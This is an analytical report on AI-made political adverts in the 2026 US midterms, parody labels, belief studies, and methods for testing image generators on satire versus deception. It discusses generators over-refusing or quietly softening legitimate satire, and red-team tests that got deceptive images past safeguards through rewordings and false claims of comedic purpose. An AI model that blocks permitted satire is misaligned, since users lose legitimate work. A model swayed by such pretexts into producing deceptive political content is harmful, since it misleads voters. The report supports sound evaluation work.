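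### What the 2026 campaign record contains

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count by PolitiFact's Loreben Tuquero reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 per cent of the adverts. The spending figure measures the use of AI, not deception or satire, so it can include an advert that used AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake.

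By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent did not disclose the use of AI. Nearly half the adverts showed deepfakes of real politicians, according to *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Ads Ahead of Midterms* (Gil, 2026). Only 30 states required AI disclosures in political adverts, so many sponsors may not have broken any law.

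The share without a label may be higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), an earlier release, reports that the researchers found adverts partly by searching for AI disclaimers. This made labelled AI adverts easier to find than unlabelled ones.

The earlier release also suggests that money went disproportionately to adverts without labels. By September, the researchers had found 164 adverts and just under $80 million in spending. Those without a disclaimer made up 69 per cent of the adverts but 78 per cent of the spending, an average of about $550,000 each, compared with about $345,000 for those with one. Statewide races cost more and disclosure rules vary by state, so the difference does not establish that sponsors hid AI to make their adverts more effective.

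Some of the most openly comic material came from Michigan. Jackson described a fake video mocking Whitmer and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and compared the trend with a viral advert that portrayed a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman. In June 2026, Nesbitt's campaign released three fully AI-generated adverts against Jocelyn Benson, a Democratic candidate for governor, all with the disclaimers state law required. Bridge Michigan describes one in which the Statue of Liberty comes to life and appears to crush two of Benson's allies, a scene no reasonable viewer would mistake for news footage.

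An expert quoted by Bridge Michigan said that satire and parody are protected "no matter what". This fairly describes how Michigan treats adverts like Nesbitt's, but it is too broad, since a parody can still be defamatory if viewers reasonably take it as fact. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) counts Michigan among about 29 states with laws on election deepfakes, many of which require disclosure rather than ban the content.

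| Video | Disclosure | Called satire? | Main risk of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRSC's Schumer advert | Small mark in the corner, plus YouTube's label | No | Invented footage of a real quotation without its context |
| NRSC's Talarico advert | Small text, mostly faint | No, a "dramatic reading" | Invented remarks mixed with real posts |
| Paxton's Cornyn advert | Small text at the end | Yes, in that text | Low, because the scene is a visual joke |
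| Blakeman's series | Often at the end, sometimes missing | Yes, by the candidate | Varies from *South Park* figures to a realistic Hochul |
| Nesbitt's adverts of June 2026 | Yes | Yes, by Bridge Michigan | Low, because the scenes are impossible |

No one has proven that any of these videos was falsely presented as satire. The committee's adverts mislead most clearly about someone's words, but the committee did not call them satire. The clearest deception in recent campaigns is the New Hampshire robocall that cloned President Biden's voice, which had no disclosure and no recognisable joke. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign also mixed fake images of Donald Trump hugging his former health adviser Anthony Fauci with real photographs, without disclosing it.

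Another Paxton advert is harder to classify. It shows an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon while delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. The crayon is clearly mockery, but a viewer could still believe Talarico had said the words, or something close to them. According to Rogelberg, Talarico told voters, "They are lying about a candidate in this race".

An obviously fake scene can still mislead people about a politician's views. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative non-profit group, ran an AI advert showing Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" from *The Sound of Music* that celebrates "changing the gender of all your offspring". Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, found that Talarico had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another of the group's adverts showed him rolling out a welcome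 mat at the border. It used part of a real remark but left out his call for "a lock on the door". The group's AI adverts about him had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June.

A label such as "AI-generated parody" would correct a viewer who thought Talarico had really sung the song, but not one who concluded that he supported surgery for children. This limits what any label can achieve, but it isn't a sufficient reason to withdraw the exemption, because cartoonists have always exaggerated their targets' positions.

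### Why a self-applied label loses value

A parody label that users add themselves is useful evidence of intent only while satirists use it much more often than deceivers do. Suppose that 95 per cent of satirists and 10 per cent of deceivers add one. A satirical post is then 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 times as likely as a deceptive one to carry the label. If the label protects posts from removal, deceivers have a reason to add it too. Once 90 per cent of them do, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the label is almost useless as evidence of intent.

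Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts, of which 800 are satire and 200 are deceptive. Without labels, a post chosen at random has a 20 per cent chance of being deceptive.

| Deceivers who add the label | Ratio | Labelled posts | Share of labelled posts that deceive | Share of unlabelled posts that deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 780 | 2.6% | 81.8% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 820 | 7.3% | 77.8% |
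| 50% | 1.9 | 860 | 11.6% | 71.4% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 940 | 19.1% | 33.3% |

In the last row, a labelled post is almost as likely to be deceptive as a post chosen at random. A missing label is still some evidence of deception, but acting on it would do more harm than good. If the platform removed every unlabelled post, it would delete 20 deceptive posts and 40 satirical ones, and the other 180 deceptive posts would stay up.

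These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for satire. The midterm figures suggest that American campaign advertising is far from the situation in the last row, since only 27 per cent of the adverts in the October count disclosed their use of AI. That could change quickly if an exemption depended on a label, because adding a word to a title is easy.

The calculation concerns what a moderator can infer about the maker from a label. A label can also warn viewers, even if the maker is dishonest. Someone who writes "AI PARODY" in large letters across a fake confession is much less likely to deceive anyone. Deceivers will therefore prefer labels that satisfy the rule without alerting the audience, such as faint text, an end card or a hashtag that viewers must scroll to see. A platform that exempts labelled satire should check whether viewers can see the label, not just whether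 it exists.

American courts have blocked states from forcing satirists to display very large notices, but a private platform can require a readable notice for its exemption. It can also consider evidence that takes longer to fake, such as an account's history of satire. Considering that history favours established satirists over newcomers, so it should count in a satirist's favour but not be required.

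### Experiments on belief and labels

People sometimes believe satire, especially when it fits their politics. For *Too Many People Think Satirical News Is Real* (2019), Garrett, Bond and Poulsen repeatedly surveyed more than 800 Americans about false claims circulating online. Twenty-three of the claims came from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, and at least 15 per cent of Republicans confidently believed eight of them. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that a claim from The Onion about Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway was true. The survey covered written satire before generative AI. The researchers asked about the claims without showing people the original articles, so the results are better evidence of what people believe once a joke has lost its context than of how they react to the joke itself.

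Vaccari and Chadwick tested the loss of context directly in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020). They used a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele voices a deepfake of Barack Obama that appears to insult Trump. They showed 2,005 people in Britain either the full video, in which Peele reveals the trick, or one of two shorter clips without the reveal. About 16 per cent of participants believed that Obama had used the insult. Removing the reveal did not significantly change that share, but it made people less certain. About 35 to 37 per cent of those who saw a shortened clip did not know whether he had said it, compared with about 28 per cent of those who saw the full video.

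For satire, this means an unlabelled repost may cause more doubt than false belief. But a former president was unlikely to say the insult in public, and a more plausible invention, such as Talarico's comments on his own posts, might fool more people. Doubt is also harmful. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may decide "I'm not going to believe anything", and Farid warned that politicians who post deepfakes give people good reason to question their genuine videos.

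A notice that something is humour can reduce belief in it. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (2019), Garrett and Poulsen compared warnings from fact-checkers, warnings from other users, and a notice that the publisher described itself as a source of humour. In an online experiment with 218 people, only the humour notice made people less likely to believe false political posts and less inclined to share them. It worked best on people who were already inclined to believe the posts. A second experiment with 299 people had similar results. The samples were small, but the finding is encouraging for satire because a post can be labelled as humour without accusing anyone of lying.

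If the notice leads fewer people to share a joke, it also shrinks the satirist's audience, even if the remaining viewers find the joke no less funny. These experiments measured belief and sharing rather than amusement, so they do not settle whether a label "would kill the joke", as Judge Mendez put it. The effect probably depends on the label, since a notice before a deadpan interview reveals the joke in advance, while a word in the corner of an absurd cartoon gives nothing away.

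Warnings about realistic deepfakes are less effective. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence, and some first read a warning that it was fake. Most people still relied on the video when answering questions about the person's guilt, including many who said they believed the warning. The researchers caution that the task's framing may explain part of the effect, since participants could have thought the questions were about the events in the video.

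If the finding holds for political satire, a cloned voice could damage a candidate even among viewers who know it is a parody. Ridout expects campaign adverts to have the same effect on voters who recognise them as AI. But ordinary satire also tries to change how people see a politician. Influence that persists despite a label is a concern when the content invents a factual claim, such as a confession, but not when it only expresses an opinion more forcefully.

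Labelling some fakes can also make the others look more reliable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues called this *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In one of their experiments, 1,568 Americans considered whether to share news headlines. When no headlines had warnings, people were willing to share 29.8 per cent of the false ones. When some of the false headlines had warnings, people were willing to share 16.1 per cent of those and 36.2 per cent of the false headlines without warnings.

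Parody labels are not fact-checks, so the size of the effect may differ. It could still matter in a campaign where only 27 per cent of AI adverts disclose AI, because viewers used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled video is real. Satirists who label their work could then unintentionally make somebody else's fake more convincing.

### The case for accepting some abuse

Much AI satire fools few people, and a strict rule would mostly affect people who are not trying to deceive anyone. In Wack and colleagues' collection of political deepfakes from 2024, unrealistic items outnumbered realistic attacks by almost seven to one. NPR also found that Trump's supporters often shared AI images that year as jokes they did not mean literally.

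The predicted wave of deception also did not arrive in 2024. Tuquero reports that AI had no outsized role in misinformation about that year's election, and that people who wanted to mislead voters still relied mainly on older methods, such as staged or falsely described pictures. A rule aimed at AI satire would not have stopped these methods.

Wrongful removals also get less attention than abuse. The Oversight Board asked about the Musk joke on Instagram, but it never asks about most users' appealed posts. Satirists who expect a removal may stop making jokes about politicians. Abuse of the exemption at least leaves a video that opponents can answer, as Talarico did.

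This is a strong argument against narrowing the exemption for everyone, but it relies heavily on evidence from 2024. Fakes have since become more realistic, and campaigns have spent far more on them. Farid called the Talarico deepfake "hyper-realistic" and thought most people would not immediately recognise it as fake. The average also does not reflect differences in harm, since one convincing fake call about an election can do more damage than fifty bad caricatures.

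Removal is therefore a poor response to most suspected abuse, and a platform's label on the video itself is usually better. Platforms should remove content only when a label cannot prevent serious harm, as with false voting instructions, threats and hateful content that only pretends to criticise hatred.

### The four test cases and their possible abuse

A cartoon of a head of state as a baby is hard to use for deception. But if the drawing mocked the leader's ethnicity, its creator could still use the exemption to excuse hatred, and a parody label would not prevent that.

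Newsom has posted a real counterpart to the photorealistic arrest, an AI video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. Dale describes much of Newsom's AI content as clearly fake and satirical. A whole administration in tears is a strong hint that the video is fake, but a plausible still of one politician in handcuffs gives viewers no such hint. If the still is labeled only in its caption, the next person to share it can drop the caption and leave viewers at least unsure whether the arrest happened.

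The video with the cloned voice should carry the word "parody" in both the picture and the audio, since people may listen without watching. Even a good label may not undo the effect of hearing a candidate confess to something in a familiar voice. A satirist who wants to avoid misleading people can make the script absurd, as Kohls partly did.

A small disclaimer is most dangerous on a joke notice that gives a false polling date. Its maker could point to the word "satire" at the bottom, but a voter in a hurry reads only the date. Platforms should remove any notice with a believable false date, even if it is labeled. Readers can tell from an impossible date that the notice is a joke, even without a label, and the date stays in the image unless someone edits it.

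## How to test an image generator on political satire

Most published tests of image generators measure how often a generator produces images it should have refused. A test of political satire also has to include acceptable satire requests and measure how often the generator refuses them.

### Pairing deceptive and satirical requests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of Claude's text responses, not images, using 600 requests modelled on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to obtain election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8 per cent.

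Anthropic combines both kinds of error in one score. Sonnet's score of 99.8 per cent on 600 requests means it gave one wrong response, but readers can't tell whether it wrote misinformation or refused to help a campaign. Even a model that refuses none of 300 legitimate requests could have a true refusal rate of up to about 1 per cent.

Satire can look almost identical to misinformation, unlike campaign leaflets, which are fairly easy to tell apart from it. The two requests in a satire test should therefore involve the same politician, subject and degree of realism, and differ only in what makes one of them a joke.

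For the photorealistic arrest, one request could show ordinary police officers making the arrest and the other could show circus clowns making it. For the polling notice, one request could give a wrong but possible date and the other 31 February. A test of a video generator could pair a plausible confession in a candidate's cloned voice with an absurd one that has a parody notice built into the picture and sound. The cartoon of a head of state as a baby has no similar deceptive version, but it is still worth including as an easy case, because a generator that refuses it probably refuses any picture of that person.

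Pairing a satirical request with a deceptive one on the same subject helps explain why a generator fails. If it refuses both, the name or subject probably triggered the refusals. If it draws both, it has failed to detect the deception. Alongside the two error rates, a tester should report the number of pairs in which the generator drew the satire and refused the deceptive image.

Some pairs of prompts should differ only in the user's stated purpose. A tester could request a picture of the same plausible arrest with and without a claim that it is for a comedy. The picture would be equally deceptive in both cases, so a generator that produces it only when the prompt includes the claim is vulnerable to false claims of satire. Results for these pairs should be reported separately, because a check of the picture alone could not distinguish the two requests.

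The tester also has to decide which refusals are errors. A company can lower its over-refusal rate by writing a policy that allows less. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora 2 did not support text-to-video generation of public figures at launch. Refusing a harmless caricature of a president was therefore correct under OpenAI's rules. A fair report would give separate figures for satire that the policy excludes and satire that the software blocks by mistake.

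*OVERT* (2025) is a general two-sided test for image generators, with 4,600 harmless prompts that seem risky and 1,785 unsafe ones across nine safety categories. The harmless prompts are synthetic and designed to trigger refusals, so the results would overstate how often ordinary users get refused. A satire test built from deliberately difficult jokes would have the same limitation.

### Varying party, country and language

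Error rates that combine results for both parties can hide political bias. Suppose a generator refuses every request about one party's politicians and accepts every request about the other's. If the test covers both parties equally, the generator will accept half the deceptive requests and refuse half the satirical ones, which looks like random guessing. Reporting the error rates separately for each party would reveal the bias.

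Testers should match politicians by office and fame, because a generator may render a president's face much more accurately than a regional minister's. They can then put the matched politicians into the same joke. Some jokes, like the portrait of the senator in drag, depend on one politician's record, so a test also needs jokes written for each politician, ideally by people who dislike that politician.

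A generator may show bias in what it draws as well as in what it refuses, for example by producing a biting caricature of one leader and a flattering one of another. Anthropic checks for something similar in text by comparing how fully Claude answers requests from opposing political viewpoints. Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 per cent. Anthropic has published the method and the data so that others can repeat the test.

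The choice of countries matters because models may refuse more often when asked to criticize governments that punish criticism, as the Oversight Board found with text. A refusal could also be correct under one country's rules and an error under a company's global policy, so the tester has to state which rules apply. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), for example, tests two image generators partly against China's interim rules on generative AI.

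Native speakers should write the requests in each language, because jokes translated from English may lose the wordplay or local references that mark them as satire.

All these comparisons require many requests. Suppose a generator wrongly refuses 5 per cent of satire about one party and 10 per cent about another. A tester would need about 435 satirical requests per party for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A test with 20 or 30 requests can reveal a missing safeguard but is too small to detect a moderate political bias.

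### Grading the pictures

A generator can accept a satirical request and then leave out the joke. If a user asks for a senator stuffing cash into a suit and gets a dignified portrait, a test that counts only refusals records a success. Graders should count the portrait as over-refusal, because it lacks the satire the user requested.

This kind of softening is a design choice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the product's thinking mode, which reasons before it draws, to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. This training helps against deception but harms satire, so a test has to measure its effect on both.

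Several judges should grade each picture, since judges differ in strictness. *SpecEval*, the audit of 16 text models against their developers' rules, used three AI models as judges, of which Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively lenient and GPT-4.1 relatively harsh. Each of these two also slightly favoured its own answers when applying its developer's rules. OpenAI takes the consensus of ten judgements by its grader, which reduces random variation but not a bias that all ten share. Using judges from different developers would do more to reduce that bias.

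Human judges should decide whether a picture could fool people. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) found that three leading chatbots failed to recognise unwatermarked Sora videos as AI-made in 78 to 95 per cent of prompts, so a chatbot may be a poor substitute for an ordinary viewer. The judges should include supporters and opponents of the politician shown, because people are more likely to believe satire that fits their politics.

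The judges who decide whether a picture could deceive people should see only the picture, as someone scrolling through a feed would. If they know the request was for satire, they may find the joke more obvious than it is. Other judges can then compare the picture with the request and decide whether the picture kept the joke.

### OpenAI's tests of its image generators

In April 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts it had written to produce forbidden images of many kinds, including sexual and violent ones. In instant mode, which generates images without extra reasoning, a grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 images broke the policy. OpenAI counted how many of those 685 its safeguards caught. In thinking mode, it ran the same prompts more than once because the first run produced too few forbidden images to measure the safeguards well.

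| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the policy | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3% of forbidden images) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

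OpenAI correctly describes the instant-mode result as 99.1 per cent safe, but that figure depends heavily on the 2,427 images that didn't break the policy in the first place. The checks missed 3.9 per cent of the forbidden images, which is a more useful measure of how well they work. In thinking mode they missed one forbidden image in eight, but the overall result was almost the same, at 99.2 per cent safe, because the generator made far fewer forbidden images.

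The two checks tended to fail on the same pictures. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 forbidden images. The prompt check caught 60 of those, or 69 per cent, compared with 77 per cent of all forbidden images. If the checks' errors had been independent, about 20 images would have got past both, instead of 27.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 2,427 acceptable images the checks would have blocked, although it could probably calculate this from the same test. That figure would still be only a rough guide to over-refusal, since every prompt was an attempt to get a forbidden image. The April results also have no separate row for politics.

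In September 2026, OpenAI published results by category for the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, and for Images 2.0. These are the political rows:

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Forbidden image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in forbidden images shown, so the two-thirds drop from Images 2.0 to Sunburst in this table is weak evidence of improvement. The counts are probably tiny. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of political prompts, but all the percentages fit a set of 282, with three forbidden images for Images 2.0, one for Sunburst and two for Flare.

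If Images 2.0 did fail on only three prompts, the test could not have established an improvement, even if the new model had failed on none. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and considers only those where exactly one model failed. For a significant result at the 5 per cent level, the new model would have had to succeed on at least six prompts where Images 2.0 failed, with no new failures. One failure in 282 is also compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2 per cent.

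About nine in ten political prompts led to a safe image, but OpenAI doesn't report whether these images kept any political criticism or were just bland.

The "other" category is even harder to interpret. It combines religious satire with religious figures, fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and image-based requests. OpenAI blocked 23.9 per cent of Sunburst's results in this category, but a reader can't tell how much of that was satire. The fake arrest could also belong here, as a compromising depiction of a real person, so the political row may omit some of the political deepfakes that matter most.

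Results from different cards are not comparable either. Across all categories, forbidden images from Images 2.0 in instant mode reached the user in 0.9 per cent of cases in April, but in 1.64 per cent in September's comparison. OpenAI had evidently changed the test or the safeguards, so a reader who compared Sunburst's 1.09 per cent with the April figure would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse.

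OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced another version of the generator on 4 November, so the September figures describe an earlier version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the new one, covering safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. An auditor of the current product should start with that card.

Neither the April nor the September card gives a rate for wrongly blocked satire. Even a low rate would affect many people, because OpenAI says users make 4 billion images a week with its products. If one request in a thousand were for political satire, and the checks wrongly blocked 1 per cent of those, they would block about 40,000 satirical pictures a week.

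OpenAI has published both error rates for video. It reported that, in tests, Sora 2's checks caught 95.52 per cent of forbidden political persuasion and correctly allowed 98.67 per cent of harmless content in the same category. The harmless content wasn't specifically satire, but the figures show that OpenAI can measure over-refusal and is willing to publish the result. Doing the same for satirical images would require only a suitable set of requests.

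### Tests by outsiders

Outside groups mostly rely on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules to measure how often it does. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran an influential early test in March 2024. It sent 40 requests about that year's US election to four image generators and got election disinformation in 41 per cent of attempts. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65 per cent.

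NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, tested Sora 2 two weeks after its launch. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) used 20 false claims that had recently spread online. They left out claims about named public officials because OpenAI's policy was to refuse videos of public figures. Sora produced a video for 11 claims on the first attempt and for a total of 16 after up to two rewordings.

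The safeguards also changed, or at least behaved differently, within days. On 10 October, NewsGuard obtained videos resembling Volodymyr Zelensky without naming him. The same request failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October. A test result therefore needs a date, and one success or refusal doesn't establish how a generator normally responds.

NewsGuard then tested Google's Nano Banana Pro, released on 20 November, with 30 false claims (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). Five claims came from each of six areas, including US and European politics. The generator produced a convincing image for all 30 on the first attempt. Nine requests involved public figures. In three cases it added credible details that the testers had not requested, such as the face of a real news presenter. PetaPixel's *Google's Nano Banana Pro AI Model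 Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) also reported few safeguards against recreating someone's likeness.

Midjourney had become much stricter by August 2024, when NewsGuard found that it blocked every request for a picture of Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Such a ban looks like a large improvement on a test like NewsGuard's, but a paired test would also give Midjourney an over-refusal rate of 100 per cent for satire of either man, unless the tester accepted the ban as part of the policy.

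In January 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* compared Nano Banana Pro with Seedream 4.5, a generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. The main test used 315 harmful prompts in eight categories, including public figures and humiliating content. Both generators refused about 21 per cent of the prompts, so the refusal rate alone would have made them look equally safe. When the researchers also counted harmless images as safe, they rated 52 per cent of Nano Banana Pro's results as safe and 40 per cent of Seedream's. For public figures, the safe rate reached 62.5 per cent.

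The January test is poorly suited to satire, however. The researchers removed harmless prompts, so they couldn't measure over-refusal. Their examples of unsafe images from Nano Banana Pro include humiliating and hateful caricatures. Some of those may deserve to fail, but political cartoonists routinely use caricature to demean politicians. A generator could score better on such a test by drawing fewer political cartoons.

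### Why outsiders report much higher rates

The closest comparison is for Sora 2, because OpenAI and NewsGuard tested it within weeks of each other. OpenAI's checks missed about 4.5 per cent of forbidden political persuasion, while NewsGuard got Sora 2 to make videos for 80 per cent of the false claims it tried. These results can both be accurate because the tests measured different things. For example, one of NewsGuard's videos was a false news report about a soft-drink company's sponsorship, which is hardly political persuasion. OpenAI also warned that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

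News claims are a particularly difficult test for an image generator. NewsGuard chose claims that had spread in the preceding weeks, so a model might have to search for them to identify them as false. Checking the finished picture may not reveal the problem, because it can show an ordinary news studio with a presenter and a headline. By contrast, many of the images in OpenAI's tests, such as gore or nudity, can be recognised as forbidden without any knowledge of the news.

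OpenAI also defines failure differently from NewsGuard, counting images that break its policy, while NewsGuard counts any image that would make a false claim more convincing. When NewsGuard tested Nano Banana Pro, Google's general policy prohibited misleading claims intended to deceive, but Google had no published ban on pictures of public figures. NewsGuard could therefore count a picture of a politician at a podium as a failure even if Google would accept it as long as nobody used it to deceive.

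Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. NewsGuard counted a claim as successful if any of up to three wordings worked, which raised Sora's figure from 55 to 80 per cent. If a strict generator complied with 10 per cent of requests and each attempt were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 27 per cent of the time. A three-attempt rate is a fair estimate of the risk from a persistent deceiver, but it shouldn't be compared with a rate for single requests.

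OpenAI's percentages are lower partly because most of its prompts didn't produce a forbidden image before the checks ran. For Images 2.0 in instant mode, 78 per cent of the images were acceptable.

NewsGuard's samples were small, but 30 successes out of 30 would be very unlikely if the true rate were below about 88 per cent, and 16 out of 20 would be unlikely if it were below 56 per cent. The results are therefore strong evidence that these generators would illustrate recent false claims on request. NewsGuard didn't include any satire, so the results don't show whether the generators could distinguish it from deception.

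### False alarms when deception is rare

A paired test makes a checker's warnings look more reliable than they will be in practice, because half the requests in the test are deceptive. On a real platform, the share of deceptive requests may be much lower.

Suppose a platform has 990,000 satirical posts and 10,000 deceptive ones, so 1 per cent of the total are deceptive. A checker catches 90 per cent of the deceptive posts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the satire. It therefore flags 9,000 deceptive posts and 99,000 satirical ones, which means only about 8 per cent of its flags are correct.

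In a paired test with 300 deceptive and 300 satirical requests, the same checker would flag 270 of the deceptive requests and 30 of the satirical ones, so 90 per cent of its flags would be right. A company could truthfully advertise that figure, but if satirical posts outnumbered deceptive ones 99 to 1, a moderator who relied on its flags would remove 11 satirical posts for every deceptive one.

| Checker | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
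|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 10,000 | 99,000 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Sora 2's published political rates | 9,552 | 13,167 | 42% |

Catching every deceptive post barely raises the share of flags that are correct, but cutting wrongful flags to 1 per cent raises it to nearly half. The reliability of a flag therefore depends most on the over-refusal rate when deception is rare. The last row is only an illustration, since OpenAI didn't measure Sora's rates on satire.

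Whether an 8 per cent chance of deception justifies blocking a post depends on the threshold, which is lower for a false polling date than for a fake arrest. For most posts, a flag at this level calls for a second look. If a second reviewer had the same error rates as the checker but made independent mistakes, 8,100 deceptive posts and 9,900 satirical ones would remain flagged, so 45 per cent of the flags would be right. However, the number of deceptive posts missed would rise from 1,000 to 1,900.

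The 1 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has published a reliable one for political images. A tester can therefore report the two error rates and let each platform apply its own estimate of the share of posts that are deceptive. Any report that gives the share of correct flags should also give the share of deceptive posts used to calculate it.

### A checklist for judging a published test

A written satire exemption is weak evidence that a generator will follow it. *SpecEval* found that text models often depart from their own developers' rules, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet following Anthropic's 84 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash following Google's 64 per cent. Those were older models and *SpecEval* didn't test images, but the gap is large enough that an auditor should test the generator itself and not just compare policies. These questions help to judge a test that someone else has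 published:

- Does it include satire that the policy allows, and report a separate error rate for it?
- Whose rules define a failure? Claude models often failed OpenAI's rule that refusals should be brief, according to *SpecEval*, but Anthropic never promised to follow that rule.
- Is the rule clear enough to grade? *SpecEval* found that imprecise wording led judges to mark answers as violations even when they respected the purpose of the rule. "Could confuse authenticity" may cause the same problem unless the tester specifies who might be confused.
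- How many failures does each percentage represent, and is it a share of all requests or only of the forbidden images?
- Who graded the pictures, and did they check whether a satirical request kept its joke?
- Which version did the testers use, on what date, and how many attempts did they allow? A newer version isn't always better. In *SpecEval*, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules less closely than the older GPT-4o.
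- Are there separate results for each party, country and language, with enough requests to support a comparison?
- Can another group repeat the test? Publishing every deceptive prompt would help people misuse the generator, but the testers can publish the satirical half and the grading rules, and share the rest with researchers they trust.
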